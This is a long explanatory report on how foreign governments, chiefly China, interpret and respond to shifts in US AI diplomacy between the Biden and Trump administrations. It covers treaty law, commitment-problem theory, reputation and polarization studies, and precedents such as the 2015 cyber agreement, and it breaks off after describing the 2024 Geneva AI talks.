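# How foreign governments read and respond to changes in US AI diplomacy between administrations

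## What is US AI diplomacy, and how much of it can a new president undo?

US AI diplomacy is the part of American foreign policy that concerns artificial intelligence. It includes talks with other governments, the statements the United States joins, and the promises it makes on matters such as military use, accidents, and the testing of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time). It became a distinct field in 2023 under President Joe Biden and has continued, in a different style, under President Donald Trump, who returned to office in January 2025. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for all AI, not just AI that exceeds human ability.

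Alongside the talks, the United States uses export controls, which ban or require a license for selling certain goods and technology abroad. The controls discussed here mainly cover advanced AI chips. They are domestic regulations, so the Commerce Department can rewrite them without other countries' consent, but foreign governments still see them as part of American policy.

An administration, meaning a president and the officials the president appoints, lasts four or eight years. The next president inherits its promises and may think them a mistake. How hard a promise is to drop depends first on its legal form, and nearly everything the United States has promised about AI takes a form that a president can abandon alone.

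### The legal forms of an American promise

A treaty is the strongest form of agreement. The executive branch negotiates and signs it, two-thirds of the Senate must approve it, and the president then ratifies it (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*). The Senate can attach conditions, and a president who rejects them cannot ratify the treaty. Arms control agreements have usually been treaties. A 1961 statute generally bars the executive from binding the country to militarily significant limits on its forces or armaments without a treaty or a further act of Congress, so a binding cap on military AI would probably need one or the other.

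Leaving a treaty is much easier than joining one. The Constitution has no provision for withdrawal. Congress and the president shared the power to withdraw in the nineteenth century, but presidents came to act alone in the twentieth, and the courts have declined to stop them. When Senator Barry Goldwater challenged President Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without settling who holds that power.

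The newest test is the UN climate convention, which the Senate approved unanimously in 1992 and which Trump announced in January 2026 that the United States would leave. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, expect the exit to stand, although the former State Department legal adviser Harold Koh argues that leaving a treaty should require the same consent as joining it. The exit takes effect a year after notice, so even a treaty gives other governments more of a delay than a guarantee that the United States will stay. A president who took office in 2029 could probably rejoin based on the 1992 Senate vote, and Nevitt and Patel estimate that the country could be back in the convention and the Paris Agreement within 120 days.

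Foreign governments have no AI treaty to rely on that includes the United States as a party. The closest candidate is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the Biden administration signed in September 2024, but the United States would have to ratify it to become a party.

More than 90% of binding US international agreements, by the estimates Mulligan cites, are executive agreements, which never go to the Senate as treaties. Some rest on an act of Congress and some on an earlier treaty. Others, known as sole executive agreements, rest on the president's own constitutional powers, and a later president can end them without asking Congress. Nevitt and Patel classify the Paris Agreement on climate change as a sole executive agreement. Obama joined it, Trump left, Biden rejoined, and Trump left again.

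An act of Congress can slow a president's withdrawal from an international commitment. The law under which the United States joined the World Health Organization reserves the right to withdraw on one year's notice. Trump gave notice in 2020, and Biden cancelled it before the year ran out. The delay changed the outcome only because an election fell within that year. Trump gave notice again in January 2025 and was still president when the notice period ended. AI diplomacy has made little use of either kind of executive agreement.

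US AI diplomacy has relied on political commitments, which are public promises between governments that are not legally binding. The president can make such a promise without Congress and, as Mulligan notes, can also drop it without Congress. Political commitments can still matter. The Helsinki Accords, which 35 nations signed in 1975, were one, and they carried moral and political weight for years. In 1969 a Senate committee complained of "commitment by accretion", by which it meant that repeated presidential declarations come to feel like an obligation although no single one of them is.

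This category includes the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety of November 2023 and a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists the military-use understanding among the texts that the State Department has reported to Congress.

US law mainly requires the government to report such promises. A 2022 amendment to the Case-Zablocki Act obliges the Secretary of State to send Congress, every month, the text of non-binding instruments that could significantly affect foreign policy, and to publish many of them. eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), the federal regulation that implements the act, covers every agency that negotiates international agreements, which would include the Treasury. But the act exempts instruments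 that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. It also does not clearly require anyone to write down a non-binding oral promise. The chair or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee can bring an instrument under the reporting duty by writing to the Secretary, though that helps less when no text exists.

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, reached an understanding on military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, but it appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The public knows of it from a television interview with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. In the remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first said it covered "any military decisions", then that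 it barred AI from acting alone in "major military actions", then that no "major military operation" should start without a human being. A later president could honour only the narrowest of these versions and claim to have kept the agreement.

Two governments can also publish parallel readouts, which are each government's own written summary of their meeting. There is no common text, so they agreed on at most what appears in both summaries. The Biden–Xi understanding of November 2024 on AI and nuclear weapons took this form, as did the results of the Washington summit of September 2026, including the incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* drew on a White House statement and a one-page Chinese summary that was "light on details", and attributed the agreement to use the name "super intelligence"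 to the White House alone. American law sets no procedure for issuing a readout, and a new president who dislikes one can stop repeating it without renouncing it.

The weakest commitment an administration can make is a promise to meet again. The White House's fact sheet on the Trump–Xi summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a US–China dialogue on SI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet as saying that the next exchange would "occur by November 2026". An administration can make or end such a promise without any legal act, and the promise lapses if nobody sets a date. US and Chinese officials met only once in the AI dialogue that the Biden administration opened.

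### Who does the talking

In 2024 the White House and the State Department led AI diplomacy for the United States. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council staff and Seth Center of the State Department headed the US delegation to talks with China in Geneva that May. Their Chinese counterpart, Yang Tao, ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

By September 2026 the Treasury had taken over the lead in US AI talks with China. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese press, says that Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the first AI dialogue of Trump's second term, and that officials are preparing the next round, set for 27 November, through the two countries' trade consultations. More senior officials were now handling AI, as one item in a larger economic negotiation.

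Chinese officials negotiate on AI with the US Treasury, but the Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, oversees export controls and can change China's access to advanced chips. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept export controls out of the discussion when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system in Manhattan on 20 September. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Commerce took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Bessent had earlier voiced differences with Lutnick over chips, but afterwards played them down, saying all officials were committed to following Trump's instructions.

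Trump also makes statements about AI on his own. On the Saturday when the two governments announced the incident channel, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that the leading country does not open its technology to the other. But in prepared remarks on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Well before any change of president, foreign officials have to decide which of these statements is American policy.

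On the Chinese side, Xi makes the final decisions. The Foreign Ministry publishes the readouts, and Xinhua, the state news agency, carries the official account. Bessent's counterpart on trade was already He Lifeng.

Unofficial talks also take place alongside this official dialogue. Track 2 talks bring together experts and former officials, and in Track 1.5 talks serving officials join them in a private capacity. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and security since 2019, across two changes of president. Participants can try out wording that a government is not yet ready to endorse and report back to officials at home. They cannot commit their governments to anything, and a government that dislikes the result can truthfully say it did not take part.

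### How outsiders can tell what a government made of an offer

Governments seldom publish their private views of American proposals. For allies, outsiders can at least consult parliamentary debates, published strategies and a free press. They have much less evidence about China's views, and most of it comes from people with a reason to slant it.

Readouts are the usual place to start because each government chooses its words and stands behind them, but it chooses them largely for its own public. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two readouts of the May 2026 summit and found that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine, and that both claimed "stability" but meant different things by it. The accounts of Shenzhen also diverge. Bessent spoke of an agreement about military decisions. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans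 Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is one leader's proposal about AI in general, so it is compatible with Bessent's version but does not confirm it. When two readouts match on a specific point, the evidence is fairly good. A point that only one side reports may be an embellishment, or the other side may have preferred not to publicize it.

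The vice-premier who represented China in the 2026 talks far outranks the Foreign Ministry department head who did so in 2024. The change may have had more to do with how the Americans arranged the talks than with what the Chinese thought of them. Governments match rank with rank, and once Washington had given the subject to its Treasury Secretary, He Lifeng was the natural counterpart. Beijing may also have taken the 2026 talks more seriously.

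Official Chinese media show what the leadership is willing to let people read. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, called the September exchange "candid, in-depth and constructive", a stock diplomatic phrase that could describe a productive meeting or an unproductive one. Commentary is livelier but less reliable. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators attributed US interest in AI talks before the September summit to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. That explanation is flattering to Chinese readers, and Beijing would have reason to let it circulate whether or not its officials believed it. Official silence is also hard to interpret. On 21 September Beijing had not said whether it accepted the alert system, but by 26 September both governments had announced one.

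Scholars at Chinese universities and state think tanks often give the fullest explanations, and some advise ministries. Their writing is useful for learning which arguments are circulating, but it doesn't establish Beijing's position. A scholar may be testing an idea on an official's behalf, trying to persuade officials who disagree, or guessing, and a foreign reader usually cannot tell which. A lack of open dissent is also weak evidence of agreement, because there are political limits on what academics may publish.

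A government's later actions are harder to fake than its statements, because acting usually means giving something up. If Chinese officials answer the incident channel when an American calls, that will be stronger evidence than the wording of any readout. But actions come later and can have more than one cause. In November, Bessent observed that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, and took this as a sign that China was building its own chip industry. He may well be right, but he had American policy to defend, and the few orders could also reflect official pressure on buyers or doubt that the licences would last.

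### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | The United States, China and other governments endorse the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in Britain. |
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree in California to open government talks on AI. |
| 14 May 2024 | American and Chinese officials hold those talks in Geneva. |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. |
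| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office and revokes Biden's executive order on AI. |
| 11 February 2025 | The United States and Britain decline to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. |
| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces the end of Biden's worldwide rule on AI chip exports. |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing. |
| 26 September 2026 | The two governments announce the incident channel after a summit in Washington. |
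| 16 November 2026 | The Commerce Department moves to tighten limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and discuss human control of AI. |
| December 2026 | The United States hosts the G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi have agreed to meet again. |

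## Why should a change of president affect trust in an American promise?

A foreign government that accepts a political commitment from a US president has to trust both that president and the next one to keep it. Political scientists have studied this kind of trust for decades, mostly in war, alliances and trade. Little of their evidence concerns AI, but much of their reasoning applies to it.

### The commitment problem

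War damages both sides, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that governments sometimes fail to find one partly because a state may have no way to guarantee that it will keep its side of a deal. Suppose a rising power offers a weaker neighbour moderate terms. In ten years the rising power will be able to demand more, and no court or police force will stop it. The neighbour can foresee this, and may reject terms that it would accept if they were certain to last. Political scientists call this the commitment problem.

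Powell (2006) identifies two parts to the commitment problem. States may be unable to bind themselves to an agreement, and they may also have an incentive to break it. Many promises between governments work without enforcement because nobody gains by breaking them. The US–China incident channel is probably one of these, since an administration gains little by ignoring a call about an AI accident. A promise to forgo a military use of AI would be much harder to believe if that use turned out to give an advantage.

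Fearon's basic case concerns a change in the power of the state making the promise, but an election can suddenly change that state's aims while its power stays the same. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the "type shift problem". Standard models assume that each state has a fixed "type", a set of aims that other states cannot observe directly but can infer from its behaviour. If the decision-makers change, what other states learned about the old type may no longer apply.

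### Why costly signals expire

Governments try to solve the commitment problem with costly signals, which are acts that an insincere government would be unwilling to take. Patell and Guest sort them into four kinds. A government bears a sunk cost immediately, whatever happens later. A government that ties its hands incurs a cost only if it breaks its word, such as the embarrassment of abandoning a public pledge. Instalment costs fall due over time, like the upkeep of troops stationed abroad. Reducible costs come up front, but the government may recover part of them later.

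Some of these signals remain more credible than others after a president leaves office. A president who spends political capital on an AI agreement shows that he wants it, but a foreign government learns almost nothing from this about a successor who campaigned against him. Instalments are somewhat better, because a successor who abandons the agreement has to stop them, and others will notice. Tying hands looks the most promising, since the penalty could fall on whoever breaks the promise, including a later president.

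But the penalty can deter the later president only if that president would actually face it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain by it. A president elected to undo a predecessor's work might even win support by breaking the promise. Their paper is about an extreme case, in which rivals fear that American AI could threaten their survival, so the signals they need are far more demanding than anything required for an exchange of testing methods. In both cases, though, a later president may not keep the promise.

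### Does a reputation belong to the country or the leader?

If other governments judge the United States as a country, one president's broken promise will also reduce trust in the next president. If they judge presidents individually, a new one inherits neither the blame nor the credit for what the last one did.

In *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, McGillivray and Smith model states that punish the leader who broke an agreement rather than the whole country. The model starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by cheating a partner who cooperates, but both do better if they cooperate than if they cheat each other. In their example, cheating a cooperative partner yields 4, mutual cooperation 3, mutual cheating 2, and being cheated 1. Two states that play repeatedly can sustain cooperation by threatening to end it permanently after a single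 breach. The threat works if each state values a payoff next year at least half as much as the same payoff this year, because (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2.

Now suppose that other states refuse to cooperate only while the leader who cheated remains in office. The citizens can restore cooperation by replacing that leader, so a leader who cheats risks losing office. If being in office is worth an extra 2 a year, the threshold drops to (4 − 3)/(4 − 3 + 2) = 1/3, so leaders can be less patient and still find it worthwhile to keep their word. Removing the leader must also be worthwhile for the citizens. If they value next year's payoff at half of this year's, they will accept a one-time loss of up to 1 to do it.

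In the model, democracies look trustworthy because elections make it easy to remove a leader. The model fits the United States less well than it first appears to, because it assumes that all citizens want the same thing from foreign policy, and American voters do not. The threat of removal also means little to a president in a final term, who will leave office anyway.

Renshon, Dafoe and Huth tested whether reputations attach to leaders or to countries in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*. In August 2014 they gave 1,804 Americans, recruited online, a story about a territorial dispute between two countries. They varied at random whether one of them, country A, had stood firm or backed down in earlier crises, whether the same leader had been in charge then, and whether that leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy. They also varied the balance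 of military power. Participants then estimated how likely country A was to stand firm this time.

Participants put the chance that A would stand firm at about 35% if it had backed down before and 80% if it had not. When the leader was powerful and had been in office during the earlier crises, A's past behaviour changed estimates by 51 percentage points. When a different leader had been in office, it still changed them by 28 points, so more than half of the effect remained after a change of leader.

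The part due to the leader grew with the leader's power, from 16 points under a weak leader to 24 under a strong one. A second experiment, in February 2015, used a detailed story about a confrontation between the United States and Iran. The leader's part was smaller there but also grew with the leader's influence, from 5 points to 11.

Renshon and colleagues conclude that observers attach a reputation to whoever makes the decision. They expect leader reputations to matter more in areas such as national security, where democratic leaders have more discretion, than in areas such as monetary policy. American AI diplomacy is close to the extreme of leader discretion, since presidents make and drop these promises alone. A foreign government would therefore be sensible to pay close attention to the president and only some attention to the country's record.

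That is an extrapolation, because the participants were members of the American public judging whether a country would back down in a crisis, not whether it would keep an agreement. Renshon and colleagues argue that trained officials would draw these inferences more sharply than the public does, but they did not test any officials.

Evidence from real disputes also suggests that reputations attach to both leaders and states. Wu and Wolford (2018), in *Leaders, States, and Reputations*, found that military disputes were especially likely to escalate to force soon after a new leader took office or a country's political institutions changed, and that the likelihood then declined. We would expect this pattern if new leaders have a reputation to establish and their rivals have reason to test them. It suggests that a foreign government is most uncertain about a president in the first months, when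 the new administration is deciding which of its predecessor's promises to keep.

### What party polarization adds

A change of president matters less if both candidates would do roughly the same thing. For much of the period after the Second World War, the American parties agreed on the outlines of foreign policy. Kenneth Schultz, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that this is no longer a safe assumption. Carnegie Endowment (2020) draws on his work to describe how Senate approval of treaties has become steadily harder to get and commitments "expire at the end of each administration". The two trends reinforce each other, because a president who cannot get 67 votes in the Senate uses a weaker form of promise, which the other party can drop when it wins.

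Polarization can also weaken the domestic penalty for dropping a promise. Janusch argues in *Wrecking Ball-In-Chief* that voters become less likely to punish a president of their own party, even for a foreign policy decision they dislike. This undercuts the assumption in McGillivray and Smith's model that citizens will remove a leader who loses them foreign cooperation. Bäcker-Peral and Park's *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* (2023) reports four survey experiments on American support for defending South Korea, and suggests that partisanship could make even a long-standing defence commitment harder to keep.

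Myrick (2022), in *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy*, surveyed 2,008 adults in the United Kingdom in October 2018. One group read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree about policy, another read that they increasingly dislike each other, and a control group read neither. Everyone then rated six statements about the United States on a seven-point scale.

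Reading about policy disagreement lowered support for joining future international agreements with the United States by 0.18 points and belief that it would be a reliable future partner by 0.22 points. That is, it made people about 7 percentage points more likely to reject the idea that the United States would be a reliable partner. It had no clear effect on whether they thought the United States would defend Britain or maintain its existing commitments. Reading that Americans dislike each other had no clear effect on any of these views.

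These effects are small, but they came from showing a few sentences to people who already had firm opinions about a close ally. Respondents seem to have worried more about a partner whose policy would keep changing than about one whose citizens were angry. They mainly doubted new agreements, which is a problem for AI diplomacy, where almost every agreement is new.

*Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?* (Webley-Brown and Sukin, 2025) reports a larger experiment, run in August 2024 with about 6,000 people in Australia, India, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants judged an imagined American government in 2028 whose features varied at random.

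| Feature of the imagined US government | Change in favourable views (percentage points) | Change in belief that its promise of nuclear protection is reliable (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly polarized public | −17.6 | −5.3 |
| Very partisan president | −14.6 | −4.0 |
| Divided government | −8.7 | −4.0 |
| Democratic majority in Congress | +4.1 | No clear effect |
| Democratic president | No clear effect | No clear effect |

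Polarization had the largest effect, and the president's party made no clear difference. A smaller repeat of the study in Britain and the United States in June 2025, after Trump had returned to office, gave similar results. If foreign publics think this way, a new president from the party they prefer would not do much to repair trust, because another election would still follow. But polarization affected views of the US government's reliability much less than it affected whether people liked that government, and a foreign government can still sign an agreement with an American administration it dislikes.

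All of this evidence concerns the publics of friendly countries. The closest evidence on China is about hostility rather than trust. In *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, Myrick and Wang ran a survey experiment in China and also examined how rival governments behaved after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. They found no robust evidence that American polarization makes rivals more assertive.

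Party differences may matter less to Beijing than to London. In China Focus' *An Interview with Rachel Myrick*, Myrick warns that candidates of both parties could compete to sound tougher on China. If they do, Chinese officials could predict the next president's attitude fairly well but would have little reason to expect that president to keep a predecessor's concessions to them.

### What it costs to leave an agreement

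Reputation can hold a new president to a predecessor's promises only if breaking them does lasting damage. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) notes that scholars disagree about whether withdrawing from a treaty has any independent effect on cooperation. Using a dataset of all the treaties registered with the United Nations, Schmidt argues that withdrawal damages the exiting state's relations with the treaty's other members, who go on to ratify fewer agreements with it. Governments seem to learn more from being left than from watching it happen to others. China was a party to both the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate agreement when Trump withdrew from them, so it has direct experience of American exits.

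von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, expect a similar penalty for leaving international organizations. Membership is supposed to tie a government's hands, so leaving looks like going back on a commitment.

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, are more sceptical. They argue that reputation affects treaty compliance less, and in more complicated ways, than its advocates suppose, partly because a state can have different reputations on different subjects, such as being unreliable on climate but dependable on air traffic control. If so, Beijing should infer little from the American record on the Paris Agreement about whether Washington would answer a call about an AI incident. The argument is weaker when a single president leaves agreements on many subjects at once. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws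 from global agreements, will the public follow?* lists the Paris Agreement, UNESCO and the UN Human Rights Council among dozens of exits in Trump's second term. An observer could reasonably see these as a sign of a general attitude towards agreements.

### An illustration: when is a deal worth signing?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the time left in a president's term matters. Suppose that a foreign government must make a concession worth 3 now in return for a benefit worth 1 a year for five years, which it receives as long as the United States keeps the deal. The current president will certainly keep it, and the successor will keep it with probability 0.5.

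With one year left in the term, the foreign government can count on a return of 1 and has an even chance of the other 4. Its expected return is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, which only covers the cost of the concession. With three years left, the expected return is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, which exceeds the cost by 1. The table shows how this changes with the foreign government's opinion of the successor.

| Years left in the term | Expected return if the successor keeps the deal with probability 0.25 | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.75 |
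|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 3.5 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 |

Doubt about whether the next president will keep a deal does the most damage late in a term. With three years left, a foreign government that accepts the deal would end up no worse off than if it had refused, even if the successor were certain to abandon it.

Waiting can also be better than signing immediately. With one year left, the foreign government could wait until the successor takes office and then give up 3 for the remaining four years of benefits, but only if the new president wants the deal. It would then have an even chance of gaining 1, for an average gain of 0.5, compared with 0 from signing immediately. A government that stalls in an American election year may therefore be happy with the terms on offer.

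The model is heavily simplified. It leaves out the plausible case in which the current president breaks the deal, and it treats a benefit in year five as equal to one in year one. It counts a promise as either fully kept or broken, although a successor might honour the text of a deal while abandoning its purpose. It also assumes that the foreign government cannot take back its concession or make it in stages. Finally, it assumes no penalty for refusing the deal, when in practice refusal might bring sanctions.

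Probably the most important omission is the deal's effect on the successor's choice. A new president has a reason to keep a deal that has worked well for three years, and companies or officials who benefit from it will lobby for it. Negotiators use exit terms and other devices to try to make a successor more likely to keep the deal.

### The closest precedent: the 2015 agreement on commercial cyber theft

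On 25 September 2015, with 16 months of his presidency left, Barack Obama announced at the White House that he and Xi Jinping had reached an understanding about hacking. Each government agreed not to conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property to give its own companies a commercial advantage. They also promised timely answers to each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, and set up a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue and a hotline for problems with those requests. The agreement did not cover spying on governments for ordinary intelligence purposes.

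This closely resembles recent AI diplomacy. It was a political commitment between the same two countries about a technology whose misuse is hard to observe, and it came with a dialogue and a direct line.

The United States gave up very little by making the promise, since American officials had long said that their agencies did not steal secrets for American companies. China mainly gained relief from the threat of sanctions. In August 2015 the American press had reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions over commercial hacking, and Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington shortly before the summit. The administration did not impose the sanctions. By the logic of the worked example, Beijing had no need to trust Obama's successor, because it got most of the benefit immediately.

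Intrusions did fall. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. *Red Line Drawn*, its June 2016 report, describes a drop from about 60 network compromises a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have caused all of it.

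There are several other explanations. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, which showed that Washington could identify individual hackers and would name them. Xi was also reorganizing the armed forces and pursuing corruption within them, which would have made it harder for military hackers to sell stolen secrets on the side. FireEye gave weight to both these changes and American pressure. The threat of sanctions in the summer of 2015 may have done more than the promise that followed it.

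The fall may also have been smaller than it appeared. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempted intrusions into American technology and pharmaceutical firms within days of the announcement. In a case made public in 2018, the Justice Department described a group linked to China's Ministry of State Security that had been breaking into IT service providers since at least 2014 to reach their clients. Victims are less likely to notice intrusions that arrive through a supplier, so security companies are less likely to count them. I would not put much weight on the exact size of the decline, but a fall of around 90% is too large to be explained by better hiding alone.

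The agreement formally survived the change of president. In October 2017 the Trump administration and Chinese officials jointly reaffirmed the 2015 terms. Relations then deteriorated. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative reported that Chinese cyber theft had continued and cited it among the grounds for tariffs. That November a senior National Security Agency official, Rob Joyce, said that China was well outside the bounds of the agreement, and in December the Justice Department charged two members of the group that had targeted service providers. Beijing denied the accusations.

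Chinese restraint may have lapsed because the bargain behind it had gone. In 2015 restraint allowed China to avoid sanctions, but by 2018 it was facing tariffs anyway. It is also possible that much of the theft had moved to more skilled hackers, and that American investigators took until 2018 to expose it publicly. The dates fit both explanations, and neither involves a new president repudiating the agreement. Trump's officials kept the text, but Washington could no longer rely on it to restrain China.

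### How others adjusted when the United States left

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 comes closer to the standard fear. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions, and Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. The other parties did not immediately follow, and Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year while it waited to see what the Europeans could offer. The European Union forbade its companies to comply with the renewed American sanctions, and Britain, France and Germany created a payment channel for trade with Iran. These measures achieved very little, because large companies such as the French oil firm Total left Iran to keep their access to the American financial system. From mid-2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, far above the deal's ceiling of 3.67%.

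The Paris Agreement survived the first American exit much better. After Trump announced the exit in 2017, the other G20 members declared the agreement irreversible, and no other country left during his first term. Several European governments doubled their pledges to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries pay for climate measures. The increases partly made up for money that Washington had promised but not delivered.

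Iran lost more when the United States left the nuclear deal than other countries did when it left the Paris Agreement. Iran had signed in return for sanctions relief, most of which only the United States could provide. Countries in the Paris Agreement set their own targets and could carry on without the United States, although with less money and less pressure on one another. Shared AI testing standards could probably survive an American departure in the same way. A US-China channel for AI incidents could not, but China would lose little by having agreed to it.

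### When a new president helps

A change of leader can also restore cooperation that has broken down. In McGillivray and Smith's model, governments punish individual leaders, so if they stop cooperating because of one leader, they can start again when that leader leaves office.

The paper uses Jordan as its example. Gulf states cut off aid after King Hussein declined to enforce sanctions on Iraq during the crisis over Kuwait. When Hussein died in February 1999, the same states quickly offered support to his son Abdullah, although Jordan's policies had hardly changed. Yugoslavia was another case, just as the paper came out. Slobodan Milošević lost power in October 2000, and the European Union began lifting its sanctions within days.

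A new president can also drop demands that a predecessor could not abandon without humiliation. Putting a different department in charge can let both sides pretend that the old dispute was someone else's. Foreign officials can likewise accept an offer from the new administration that they publicly rejected from the old one.

The fresh start is least convincing when the new president's offer would have to last beyond an election. Joe Biden came to office in 2021 wanting to restore the Iran nuclear deal, and talks began in Vienna that April. Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that a later president would not withdraw again. The Americans replied that no president could give one. The two sides had other disputes, including one over unexplained traces of uranium, and by late 2022 the talks had stalled.

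## How did China read the Biden administration's offer of AI talks?

The Biden administration offered China talks on the dangers of AI while restricting its access to the chips that advanced AI requires. Chinese officials accepted the talks in November 2023, attended one round in May 2024, and used part of it to protest the restrictions.

### What Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) lists AI talks as one of the three main agreements they reached, along with renewed military contact and a Chinese promise to act against exports of fentanyl ingredients.

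The two governments published different accounts of what the AI talks were for. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) describes the talks, in its one sentence on AI, as a way to deal with the dangers of advanced systems and make AI safer. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists the talks as one way to strengthen "dialogue and cooperation", next to a working group on counternarcotics, and never connects AI with risk or safety. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), a two-sentence bulletin, gives no purpose for the talks.

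The Chinese account covers technology restrictions in much more detail than the American readout. Xi complained that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's interests, and called the stifling of Chinese technology "a move to contain China's high-quality development". By the ministry's account, Biden said the United States "does not seek to contain or suppress China's development" and was ready to cooperate on AI. The American readout contains neither the complaint nor the assurance. Biden said in it that the United States would keep preventing the use of its advanced technology against its own security, "without unduly limiting trade and investment".

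If each government published what it cared about, Washington thought it had secured a discussion of AI's dangers, while Beijing thought it had secured cooperation and an assurance it could cite when objecting to later restrictions. The only point about AI that appears in both accounts is that the governments would hold talks on it.

In the AI section of *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023), published the day after the meeting, Sheehan called the agreement modest and the Chinese version of it vaguer than the American one. Sheehan also warned that Chinese agencies were competing over AI. The Cyberspace Administration wrote most of China's domestic AI rules and was the lead author of its proposal for global AI governance. But the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the delegation to Britain's AI safety summit two weeks earlier, so American negotiators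 could not yet know which agency would represent China in the talks.

### What each side expected to discuss

The first meeting took six months to arrange. *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI*, a late April 2024 paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that the two governments had made little progress in defining the talks. That month, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed in Beijing to go ahead with them, according to Reuters' *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

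The two sides announced different agendas. The American agenda, quoted by Radio Free Asia, was an exchange of views on how the governments "understand and seek to address the risks of advanced AI systems". The Chinese agenda, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), had three items: the technological risks of AI, global governance, and "other issues of respective concern". Xinhua presented this list as agreed by both sides. If it was, Chinese officials were keeping to the agenda when they raised export controls.

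Before the talks, an American official told reporters that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation" and that the talks would not promote technical collaboration of any kind. American officials expected no deliverables but planned to raise China's use of AI, including by its military. Beijing could therefore expect the Americans to criticize its conduct while refusing to negotiate over the technology policies that were its main complaint about the United States.

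### Seven hours in Geneva

The delegations met on 14 May 2024 at a Geneva hotel. They talked for seven hours, with roughly nine officials on each side, according to a Bloomberg report in The Japan Times. Yang Tao chaired the meeting for China, with Seth Center and Tarun Chhabra for the United States.

The American delegation came from the National Security Council, the State Department, and the Commerce Department. The Chinese delegation came from the Foreign Ministry, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the state planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, and the Communist Party's central office for foreign affairs.

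The next day, the White House published its summary, *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), and Yang's department posted China's on social media. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reproduced the Chinese summary in full.

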